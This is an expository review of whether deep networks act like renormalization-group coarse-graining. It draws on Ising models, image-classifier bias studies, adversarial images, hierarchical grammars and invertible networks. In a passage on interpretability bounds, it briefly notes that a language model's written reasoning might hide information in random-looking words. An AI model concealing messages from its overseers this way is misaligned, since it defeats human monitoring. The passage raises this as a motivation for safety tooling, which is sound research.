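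Lin and Tegmark write that the desired features in most machine-learning problems are not large-scale properties, so the RG could help only in a generalized form that replaces the change of scale with another transformation. They consider it a matter of semantics whether to call the result renormalization. Their test is whether ideas such as fixed points yield insight into learning algorithms. Schwab and Mehta, who answered their criticism of the exact mapping, declined to comment on this part of the paper. But they did write that the RG often aims to preserve the long-wavelength part of a distribution, which is close to Lin and Tegmark's description of its target.

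"Supervised" is still a slightly odd word for a procedure that needs no labels, because the samples of a magnet already contain its large-scale behaviour.

### When the two meanings coincide

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, make this idea precise by letting one part of a system play the label for another. They use the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data V into a summary H while keeping information about a chosen variable E. It looks for the rule for producing H from V that minimizes

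I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes keeping any information, and β sets how much weight each bit about E gets. For small β, the best summary is pure noise. The first feature enters at a definite value of β, and further features enter at higher values.

In this setting, V is a section of a long cylinder of spins with short-range interactions, and E is everything beyond a buffer zone around V. Without the buffer, E would include spins just outside V, which mostly share short-range details with V's edge. Across a buffer of length L_B on a cylinder of circumference L, the influence of an operator falls by a factor exp(−2πΔL_B/L), where Δ = 2 − y is the exponent of its critical correlations. The most relevant operator has the smallest Δ, so its influence decays most slowly.

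In the critical Ising model (Δ = 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the bond energy), a buffer as long as the circumference reduces the spin's influence to 46% of its original strength and the bond energy's to 0.2%. The summary that best predicts the distant spins therefore depends almost entirely on the block's magnetization, and the first feature should appear at a β of about 4.8. Gordon and colleagues solved the bottleneck equations numerically on a cylinder three sites around, and both the threshold and the summary closely matched the theory.

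So the two notions of relevance coincide if the variable to predict is the distant part of the same system. This also gives a principled way to choose the block variable, and later work turned it into algorithms. In an antiferromagnet, the staggered magnetization predicts distant spins, so the method would select it automatically. If a class label replaces E, however, the same formula returns whatever predicts the label. Gordon and colleagues say that relevant features are only meaningfully defined relative to a task. Whether the tasks on which people train networks resemble the prediction of distant surroundings remains an empirical question.

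### What image classifiers use

The best-known experiment on image classification seemed to count against the analogy with renormalization, even though the case looks favourable because images have a natural notion of scale and the classes are mostly large objects. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made hybrid images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly named the texture. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and for several years researchers widely took the result to mean that such networks rely on fine surface detail.

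Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the design. The supposed textures still contained colours and pieces of outline. They also covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples of texture cues that contain shape information. Another weakness is that the usual score divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers, ignoring all others. A network that names the shape in 20 images out of 1,000 and the texture in 30 scores 0.4, the same as one that names the shape in 400 and the texture in 600.

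Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 images from each of 16 everyday categories and tested 20 people on the same images. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

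| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Shuffling leaves the inside of each piece intact. The basic ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, lost little accuracy when shuffling destroyed structure larger than about 75 pixels, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when shuffling also destroyed structure between 37 and 75 pixels. It depended mainly on parts of objects, which are intermediate in scale. Repeated block averaging, by contrast, destroys the overall layout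 last.

There are reasons for caution about the numbers. The shuffled pieces have artificial edges that can mislead a network, and in validation tests the smoothing filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in place. The experimenters also chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence. But the same method gave different results in other domains, which is harder to explain by artefacts. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images, where fields and residential areas differ in texture, lost much more performance when texture was suppressed. Networks trained on medical images, where some diagnoses depend on colour, relied more on colour. The scale that a network keeps varies with what the labels require, as expected if task relevance determines what is kept.

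Work on spatial frequency gives similar results. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad variations and high frequencies for fine detail. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched class by class for small sets of frequencies that suffice for recognition. The network ResNet-18 recognized 94% of the pictures of window screens with only about 5% of the frequencies left, compared with 66% of the full pictures. The frequencies mostly corresponded to textures, and classes with such shortcuts did worse than others when the test images were cartoons, paintings and other renditions.

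Wang and colleagues show that texture can be enough to recognize some classes, though window screen was the only one of 1,000 to pass their strictest threshold. Burgert and colleagues show that removing texture usually does limited damage. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a network may well have several ways to recognize the same object. Neither fits a network that keeps long wavelengths and drops short ones regardless of class.

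There is some evidence for a general loss of fine detail in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites an argument that this mixing weakens high frequencies with depth. It also asks whether such changes across layers exceed what reducing the number of dimensions would produce, since any such reduction loses some information.

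### Adversarial images

Adversarial images are ordinary images with a slight alteration, often invisible to people, computed to make a network misclassify them. They directly test whether fine detail is irrelevant to the network, because if it were, no small change to it should alter the answer.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial and natural images to keep only their low frequencies. When only the lowest frequencies remained, networks performed almost equally well on both kinds of image. Restoring the middle and high frequencies produced a performance gap in both convolutional networks and transformers, so the fine detail of an image can decide the output.

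This pattern comes partly from the design of the test, because an attack has to stay invisible. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) used only middle and high frequencies because it found that changes to low frequencies were perceptible. Such experiments show that networks are sensitive to fine detail, but they cannot show that networks are less sensitive to coarse structure. Reliance on texture also does not always make a network fragile. Wang and colleagues found that classes with frequency shortcuts were more robust to a standard attack than the rest, probably because the noise hardly disturbs a texture.

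*Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (Kenway, 2018) describes adversarial images in RG terms. Kenway treats each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, and an input sets the couplings of a probability distribution over the first hidden layer. Later layers transform these couplings, and he assumes that they converge to a different fixed point for each class. A small change to the input is dangerous if it has a component along a relevant direction, because that component grows with every layer and can carry the couplings to the wrong fixed point. In a robust network, no fixed point has a relevant direction, and the only inputs at risk are those that a person would also find ambiguous. Kenway notes that real layers may each do something different and that data need not be organized by length scale.

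For Lin and Tegmark, a relevant operator is a useful feature, whereas for Kenway it is a weakness. Both apply the definition correctly, but to different flows. Kenway's usage also separates relevance from spatial scale, since an imperceptible perturbation across the pixels counts as relevant if the layers amplify it.

Adversarial images alone do not refute the comparison with the RG. Irrelevance in the RG is a property of couplings, and so of whole distributions of configurations, and it does not protect a single configuration from an adversary. Suppose Kadanoff's 81 spins, in nine blocks of nine, all point up, and applying the majority rule twice gives one final spin. Reversing an ordinary majority vote of all 81 spins would take 41 flips, but 25 flips, five in each of five blocks, are enough to reverse the final spin. If every vote is as close as five to four, a single well-chosen flip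 can reverse it. Adversarial images do rule out the inference from "networks coarse-grain" to "networks are insensitive to small changes in fine detail".

### Smooth functions and long wavelengths

Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is also often cited as support for the RG picture. Gradient descent tends to fit smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. The frequency here describes how rapidly the network's output varies with its input, not the spatial frequencies within an image, so spectral bias is not a preference for long wavelengths in the image.

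How smoothly a function varies with its input can be unrelated to the length scale it depends on. The alternating sum s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄ responds to the shortest wavelength that four spins can carry, but it is linear in the spins and therefore very smooth. The sine of 1,000 times an image's average brightness depends only on the longest wavelength, but it oscillates rapidly as the brightness changes. Spectral bias favours the first function over the second.

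For photographs the two often go together because of how variance is distributed in the data. If the kernel is the inner product of the raw inputs and the data are centred, the eigenvalue that sets the speed of learning a pattern is the variance of the data along that pattern. Broad variations in brightness account for most of the variance in photographs, so a network in the lazy regime with this kernel would learn to use them first. If the checkerboard patterns had the most variance, the network would start with those instead.

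### A machine that discards short wavelengths

The strongest evidence for an RG-like selection of scales comes from unsupervised learning. *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2020) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 6,400 visible units and 1,600 hidden units on 40,000 configurations of an 80-by-80 Ising lattice. It then split the weight matrix into pairs of patterns, one on the visible lattice and one on the hidden lattice. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the machine passes the visible pattern on to the hidden layer.

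The strongest visible patterns consisted almost entirely of long waves. Their hidden partners were the same patterns with the short waves removed, up to a factor of two for the change of lattice. The weak patterns spread over all wavelengths. The pattern strengths closely matched those of ordinary block averaging, once the experimenters let the blocks overlap and adjusted their size. The same features appeared in machines trained on handwritten digits, flowers and clouds.

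This resembles a standard form of the RG in which one splits a field into waves, averages over the shortest ones and rescales. At the free-field fixed point the waves do not interact, so averaging over the short ones just removes them. De Mello Koch and colleagues call the match exact. They also computed initial weights for the flower pictures directly from the statistics of the data. Ten rounds of training from these weights gave better reconstructions than 1,000 rounds from a standard random start.

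The match is evidence about the coarse-graining more than about the flow. The training data came from a temperature of 4, far above the critical value of 2.269. At temperature 4, the exact solution of the Ising model gives a correlation length of only about 1.1 sites, so the data have almost no large-scale structure to preserve. Calling a pattern relevant because it has a large singular value also departs from the RG meaning of the word, since a singular value measures how well a pattern gets through one layer, while an RG exponent measures how a coupling grows when the same step repeats.

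De Mello Koch and colleagues also examined what determines which patterns survive by comparing the 200 strongest visible patterns with the 200 directions in which the data vary most. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, 177 of the 200 values were above 0.8. The machine was keeping the directions of greatest variance, which in a ferromagnet are the long waves.

A thought experiment separates keeping large-scale structure from keeping what predicts the answer. Flipping every second spin of the training data in a checkerboard pattern turns a ferromagnet into an antiferromagnet at the same temperature. The training equations keep their form if one also flips the signs of the weights and biases attached to those spins, and random initial weights are equally likely to have either sign. A machine trained on the antiferromagnet would therefore keep the checkerboard and similar patterns, which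 have the shortest wavelengths on the lattice, and discard long-wavelength patterns, the reverse of what it does with the ferromagnet. It would find on its own the staggered variable that physicists use to describe antiferromagnets.

De Mello Koch and colleagues leave open how labels would change what is kept. They propose to check whether the fully connected layers of supervised networks still have many small singular values, and whether their strong patterns still consist of long waves. If the label depends on a pattern with little variance, a machine that keeps only high-variance patterns will lose it.

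### Separation of scales as a guarantee

Greenspan and colleagues hope to build inspection tools that require the user to name the observables to preserve, such as accuracy on a task or the presence of a dangerous behaviour, and to state how much error is acceptable. The tools should then return a smaller set of features, an ordering by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything left out. Relevance depends on the chosen observables, so a feature can matter for one behaviour and not for another.

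The bound is the main attraction, because existing tools for interpreting networks can produce a readable summary but don't guarantee anything about what it omits. For example, a language model's written reasoning might contain information hidden in words that look random. Greenspan and colleagues want a separation of scales in which, given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded components can move the chosen observable by more than a stated amount. They distinguish this strict form from a weaker, probabilistic one, which they think is reasonably achievable.

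Adversarial images show that small changes in an image's high spatial frequencies can change the class that an ordinary classifier predicts. So if the scale is spatial frequency and the observable is the predicted class, a tight strict bound on the effect of the high frequencies fails. A probabilistic bound might still hold, since random noise usually affects the prediction much less than a computed attack of the same size. Another choice of scale, such as the eigenmodes of a kernel, might work better.

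Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales "non-trivial" and do not assume that networks have it. They point out that any statistical system can be coarse-grained, but only some have a small set of variables that makes the remaining details irrelevant to large-scale behaviour. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions. For real networks, they propose perturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring whether the observables change. If they do, the scale, the cutoff or the notion of relevance may be wrong. The network may also contain a dangerously irrelevant variable, which shrinks under coarse-graining but changes the large-scale behaviour if set to zero.

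## Where the coarse-graining rule comes from

Kadanoff chose the majority vote for his blocks of nine spins, whereas gradient descent found the filter that distinguishes + − + − from − + − +. A common argument against the comparison with the RG starts from this difference:

1. A physicist chooses the coarse-graining rule before looking at any configurations, guided by locality and symmetry.
2. A network's rule comes out of training, so it depends on the data, the loss, the architecture and the optimizer.
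3. Training can produce groupings that no rule chosen in advance would produce.
4. Therefore a layer that discards detail is not performing an RG step.

In the majority vote, the physicist groups neighbouring spins into blocks because the interactions are short-ranged. The rule treats up and down alike, which matches the symmetry of the energy when there is no magnetic field. The same rule applies at every temperature. Greenspan and colleagues point out that physics offers this guidance because distance, energy or momentum gives the variables a natural order. In a network, "nearby" could mean neighbouring pixels, related words or inputs that a kernel treats as similar. An analyst who guesses wrongly about which parts interact may get a coarse description that is cryptic or highly nonlocal.

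### A grammar of synonyms

The claims about networks are easiest to test on artificial data whose correct coarse-graining the experimenter knows. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) builds such data with the random hierarchy model, in which a class label generates a string through L levels of rules. At each level, every symbol has m alternative spellings, called synonyms, each a group of s symbols from the level below. No group spells two different symbols, so the string always determines the label. The experimenter draws the rules at random once and uses them for every string, choosing randomly among the synonyms each time.

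A small case has two classes, A and B, three intermediate symbols and three letters:

| Symbol | Spellings |
|---|---|
| A | PQ, PR, QP |
| B | QR, RP, RQ |
| P | ab, bb, ca |
| Q | ac, ba, cc |
| R | aa, bc, cb |

A string in class A might start as PQ. Spelling P as ca and Q as ba then gives the string caba. Each class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strings.

The natural way to classify a string is to replace each pair of letters with the symbol it spells and then look up the result. This halves the length of the string, as blocking spins in pairs does, but a spatial average can't make the replacement. Letters have no numerical value, so the closest thing to a block average is a count of the letters in each pair. That count is the same for ab and ba, which spell different symbols, and different for ab, bb and ca, which spell the same symbol.

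A more elaborate rule chosen in advance would do no better, because the spellings are random. If each level has eight symbols with eight spellings each, there are more than 10⁴⁷ ways to divide the 64 possible pairs into eight groups of eight, and only one is right for a given draw of the spellings.

### Finding the groups by counting

The labels contain enough information to find the groups. In the small case, every string that begins with ab, bb or ca belongs to class A. Strings that begin with ac, ba or cc divide evenly between the classes, and those that begin with aa, bc or cb all belong to B. Synonyms always have identical class frequencies, because the choice between them does not depend on the label once the symbol is fixed. Pairs that are not synonyms usually have different frequencies when the rules are random.

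With few examples, sampling noise hides these differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how many examples are enough. Starting from one class, L successive choices among m spellings give m^L possibilities for the group at a given position. They spread over mv different groups, where v is the number of symbols at each level, so each group gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. If the choices are roughly independent, the relative differences between groups have the typical size

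signal ≈ (m^L / mv)^(−1/2).

A training set of P examples from n_c classes contains about P/(n_c·mv) examples of a given class with a given group at that position. The relative sampling error is therefore

noise ≈ (P / (n_c·mv))^(−1/2).

The signal and the noise are equal when P = n_c·m^L. For eight classes, eight symbols, eight synonyms and three levels, this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. If the groups are pairs, each combination of class and pair then occurs about eight times, and the signal and the noise are both about 35%. There are 8⁸ possible strings, or nearly 17 million, so the training set contains about one in 4,096 of them.

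Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that sees only the first group in the string. The first update changes a hidden unit's response to the group μ by an amount proportional to

Σ_α a_α [ N(μ; α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P) ].

Here N(μ; α) is the number of training examples in class α that begin with μ, N(μ) is the number across all classes, and a_α is the unit's output weight for class α, which is set randomly and stays fixed. The bracket measures how over-represented μ is in class α. With enough data it is the same for all synonyms, so the unit comes to respond to them alike.

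### What trained networks learned

Cagnetta and colleagues trained full convolutional networks with L + 1 layers in the rich regime and measured the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Its size followed the estimate, n_c·m^L, over a range of depths and vocabularies. Networks with only two layers had to be trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible strings.

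To test whether the deep networks had grouped the synonyms, the experimenters replaced every group at one level of the hierarchy with a random synonym and measured the mean squared change in a layer's representation. They then divided this change by the mean squared difference between the representations of two unrelated strings. The resulting ratio is near 0 if the replacement barely changes the representation, and near 1 if it changes the representation as much as a new string would.

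With 4,096 training examples, exchanges at the lowest level stopped mattering from the second layer on, exchanges one level up from the third layer, and so on. The first layer does not show this invariance because a single linear transformation generally cannot give synonyms similar representations. The invariance appeared at about the same training-set size for all levels, and the test error fell at that size too. For networks trained on different versions of the task, the curves for the lowest level coincided when plotted against the number of examples divided by n_c·m^L.

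These results show that the networks found the right grouping. Three variations of the experiment help to show where it came from.

Cagnetta and colleagues first changed the rules that generate the data so that every group was equally common in every class, at every level and position. The strings still had a hierarchy and synonyms, but counting how often each group appeared in each class no longer revealed them. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all the strings. In the smallest version, with two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, the task is the parity problem, in which the label depends on whether the number of symbols of one kind is odd or even. A hierarchy in the data and a suitable architecture are therefore not enough for learning, and the groups must also correlate with the label.

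Changing the architecture had a milder effect. The convolutional networks' filters were exactly as wide as the groups, so the design already fixed which letters belonged to the same block. Deep fully connected networks, whose design does not fix the blocks, needed about 2^L times as many examples, or eight times as many for three levels. An architecture can therefore supply part of the coarse-graining rule by fixing the blocks, much as a lattice does for a physicist, but in these experiments only training could supply the way to summarize each block.

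The last variation kept the data and the convolutional architecture but put the network in the lazy regime, where representations barely change. With small training sets, the lazy network did as well as the rich one, because its kernel can also use correlations between single groups and the label. With more data, the rich network's error fell towards zero, but the lazy network's did not, even when the training set included nearly every string. The lazy network's upper layers never received a version of the string in which the synonyms had merged.

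Lazy networks cannot support claims about learned coarse-graining, because any summarizing their layers do follows a rule set before training by the architecture and the random initial weights. Similarly, in textbook renormalization, physicists choose the rule before seeing any configurations.

The random hierarchy model is much tidier than real data. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) lists a fixed tree and random rules among its simplifying assumptions, and says they make it possible to predict sample size. Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared the model with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated that learning would take 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they guessed the numbers of levels and synonyms, and the resulting range is wide, so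 the comparison shows only that the model isn't absurd as a picture of real images.

### Grouping without labels

Networks can also form such groups without labels. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the same kind of grammar, without class labels. These models learn to generate data by learning to remove noise from it. Synonyms also have the same context statistics, so a network can group them by context, as the program word2vec does with words that appear in similar contexts.

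Longer contexts give weaker signals. Favero and colleagues calculated that the number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grows as m^(ℓ+1), and their experiments agreed. A model trained on a moderate amount of data therefore produced strings that obeyed the lower-level rules but broke the higher ones. In classification, by contrast, the invariances at all levels appeared together. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a test of the internal representations that rewrites everything below a hidden symbol but keeps the symbol. With more training data, the representations became insensitive to such changes at higher and higher levels.

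Favero and colleagues saw a similar order in natural data. A model trained on web text produced mostly disconnected words after 10⁸ tokens (words or pieces of words) and passages that stayed coherent for longer after 10¹⁰. In generated images, the statistics of local features approached those of real photographs before the statistics of more global features did. This fits the theory, but the experiments could not check for synonyms directly because nobody knows the true synonyms in web text or photographs.

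They write that the coarse variable in the RG is always the average of a field over larger and larger regions, whereas in their models it can be a complicated function of the input, and its nature can change from one scale to the next. They call their principle a generalization of the RG. That is fair if the RG means averaging, but physicists have also used other coarse-graining rules.

### Later layers that correct earlier ones

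In a one-way RG flow, each step works on the output of the step before, and nothing at a coarse scale changes the rule used at a finer one. Networks usually train all their layers at once, so later layers can affect what earlier ones learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Backward Feature Correction* that this influence is essential to how deep networks learn.

Their example is a network that has to learn the function

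x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

An ideal network would first learn the simple part, x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and then use it to build the complicated part. But an early stage trained alone can represent only polynomials of degree four, and it will fit as much of the whole function as it can. The complicated part contains another degree-four term, 0.1x₃⁴, so the early stage may learn something like (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that should depend on x₁ alone. If training freezes that stage, later stages have to build on the wrong feature.

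When all the stages train together, the later ones gradually take over the complicated part. This leaves the early stage to fit something closer to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, so its feature improves. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that this happens for a class of functions built from layers of squares, in which each layer contributes much less than the one before. Their bound on the error in an early feature depends on the size of the first contribution not yet learned, so it shrinks as training brings in more layers. They also proved that kernel methods, which include lazy networks, cannot learn these functions from a number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs.

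They looked for the same effect in practical networks. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, for 80 rounds, until its filters stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together for another 120 rounds, those filters improved again. In other image networks of moderate width, adding layers one at a time stopped raising the accuracy after about the third layer. These experiments show that joint training helps the early layers, but not that it does so by removing the complicated part of the target. The main evidence for that explanation is the theorem.

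Some researchers have trained networks layer by layer with better results, but they attached a small auxiliary network to each layer while training it. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as an exception, because the auxiliary network can do the work of the missing later layers.

A network can learn the random hierarchy model without backward correction. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model one layer at a time, starting from the input, with roughly m^L examples. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols it receives, and outputs an estimate of the class probabilities. These probabilities are the same for synonyms, so the next layer receives nearly the same input for all of them. Ren and colleagues name coarse-graining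 and the RG among the inspirations for this strategy of solving a local problem and then repeating the solution.

Their explanation of why sequential training works also shows when it should fail. It is safe if an early layer cannot fit parts of the target that belong to later layers. In the hierarchy model, once the symbol is fixed, its spelling carries no further information about the label, so the early layer has nothing there to overfit. Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomials lack this property. When sequential training works, it can also need fewer examples than joint training. Cagnetta and colleagues alternated single gradient steps with an explicit clustering of the results, and needed about √n_c·m^L examples, or about 1,450 in the case where joint training needs 4,096.

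Later layers influence earlier ones only during training. Once trained, a feed-forward network processes its input in one direction, as an RG calculation does. Backward correction is therefore an objection to the idea that each layer finds its rule independently, but it does not rule out that the trained layers act as successive coarse-grainings.

Some numerical versions of the RG also pass information backward, from coarser steps to earlier ones, although the textbook flow does not. Tensor networks express the sum over a lattice's configurations as a product of many small arrays, which physicists then combine and truncate step by step. A method called second renormalization uses information from the coarser steps to improve the earlier truncations. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Automatic Differentiation for Second Renormalization of Tensor Networks* that this backward pass corresponds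 to backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network. On the two-dimensional Ising model, methods with the backward pass had clearly smaller errors in the free energy than the forward-only version.

### Physicists who optimize the rule

Physicists sometimes optimize their coarse-graining rule instead of fixing it in advance. Kadanoff's variational RG already had adjustable parameters, and later methods leave much more to optimization. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) trained a small network to summarize a block of spins so that the summary carried as much information as possible about the distant surroundings. The algorithm received only samples of configurations and learned a new rule at each step. Gordon and colleagues later used the information bottleneck to analyse this kind of criterion.

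For a two-by-two block of the Ising model, the learned coarse-graining rule gave all four spins equal weight, which matches Kadanoff's block spin. Repeating the procedure on a 128-by-128 lattice located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave a correlation-length exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

A harder test used dimers, short rods that cover the edges of a lattice so that every site touches exactly one rod. Theorists know from a mathematical mapping that the right coarse variables for this system behave like local electric fields, not larger dimers. The algorithm found these variables without the mapping. It also ignored pairs of strongly coupled spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as noise, although the pairs formed a conspicuous regular pattern. A restricted Boltzmann machine trained in the usual way learned quite different filters. Koch-Janusz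 and Ringel concluded that such machines do not generally perform the RG, contrary to earlier claims.

A procedure can learn its rule from data and still be renormalization. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) even treats the freedom to choose a rule as a defect of the older methods, and the information criterion greatly reduces that freedom. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to prefer that criterion by proving that a summary which keeps all the information about the distant surroundings does not lengthen the range of the interactions, so the coarse model stays manageable.

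Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, trained a hierarchy of reversible transformations to turn a magnet's strongly correlated variables into nearly independent ones. A possible drawback of this optimization is that, as they note, the resulting variables need not be those of the conventional RG, which looks for fixed points by repeatedly applying one predetermined transformation.

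### The criterion and the task

The remaining difference is in the objectives being optimized. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion depends only on the joint distribution of a block and its surroundings, and Li and Wang's depends only on the magnet's energy function. Once the physicist has chosen the block size and the form of the summary, the physical system determines the best rule. A supervised network's loss depends on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and anyone can change the labels without changing the inputs.

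In the small grammar, suppose the 54 strings stay the same but the task changes from naming the class to naming the first letter. The pairs ab, bb and ca still spell P, but each now requires a different answer. A network that treated them as synonyms would fail, so training has to produce a different grouping. An RG rule optimized on the strings alone would not change.

One could reply that predicting the distant surroundings is also a task. It is, but it is the same task for every system.

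The difference is smaller for networks that learn without labels. Favero and colleagues' diffusion models group symbols by how well they predict their neighbourhood, a criterion close to Koch-Janusz and Ringel's. The main difference is that a diffusion model trains without the buffer zone that physicists leave around a block, so it must also get the local details right.

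## Whether successive layers repeat one coarse-graining step

A stack of layers may not behave like repeated renormalization, even if training gives every layer a sensible rule for summarizing its input. Renormalization applies the same step repeatedly, and each step discards information and keeps interactions short-ranged. Networks can have any of these properties without the others.

The Ising chain has all of these properties. At coupling K = 1, a stretch of 1,000 spins carries only about 527 bits because neighbours usually agree. The 500 spins left after one step carry about 371 bits, and the 250 left after two steps carry about 229. The remaining spins don't determine the removed ones. At both steps, the same formula, tanh K′ = (tanh K)², gives the new coupling, and the remaining spins interact only with their new neighbours.

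### Classifying without discarding anything

For layers T₁, T₂ and so on, each computed from the one before, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write the rule that processing cannot create information as a chain:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

Here X is the input and H(X) is its entropy, the total number of bits it carries. Each inequality in the chain allows equality, and all of them are equalities if every layer is invertible. Under this rule, then, each layer can lose information but doesn't have to.

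In 2018 it was still a common view that image classifiers succeed by gradually throwing away what does not matter. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier that cannot throw anything away before its final stage. Each block splits the representation into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = v and v′ = u + F(v).

The block can be undone because u′ equals v, so subtracting F(v) from v′ recovers u. F can be any function, even one that destroys information, because the block also passes on F's input unchanged. The network coarsens the image by moving each two-by-two group of positions into a single position that stores four times as many numbers. This doubles the grid spacing, as with Kadanoff's block spins, but keeps every number.

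This network had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but it had 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million. A stricter version with 29 million parameters, invertible in both directions, had an error rate of 26.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues could reconstruct images from its last convolutional representation with a relative error of about three in a million. The network loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes.

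The layers before that point are still useful. The experimenters trained a linear classifier on the representation at each depth, and its accuracy rose steadily with depth, as it did for the ordinary ResNet. They also measured how strongly the network responds to small changes in a typical image. Of roughly 150,000 independent directions of change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the response (measured by squared singular values) and 10,000 for 97%. A little noise in the representation would therefore erase most of the detail. A defender of the RG picture could call that coarse-graining for practical purposes, but the amount lost would depend on how much noise they assumed.

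Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also preserve the information in their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different representations at the last token. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance h between their representations is a function of the network's weights. With the usual smooth activation functions, h is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. Some weights give the two prompts different representations, so h is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights avoid its zero set with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume onto a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

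Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several language models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

The theorem covers the finite set of possible prompts. It fails for arbitrary vectors because normalization and attention can map different vectors to the same point, as *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out. It is also fairly easy to keep a finite set of inputs distinct in a continuous space. For example, multiplying four spins by 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives a different sum for each of the 16 configurations. A majority vote loses information mainly because it can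 return only +1 or −1. So the theorem refutes the claim that a language model's layers erase the prompt, but the layers may still make parts of it very hard to recover.

### Information that is present but hard to read

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but someone who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. The paper therefore proposes measuring information by how well a restricted family of predictors, such as linear ones, can use one variable to predict another. Computation can increase information in this sense, as decryption does, so the inequality above no longer applies.

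This explains how the invertible classifier can make classes easier to separate while its total information stays constant. Coarse-graining in the RG similarly makes a block's magnetization easier to read by putting it, already present in the original spins, into one variable. But the RG then removes the other variables, which a network does not have to do.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each convolutional layer's input can be reconstructed linearly from its output in nine ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their score is the fraction of variance recovered in the input patches that the layer's filters cover. Among layers whose filters span more than one position, the score started close to 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in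 EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

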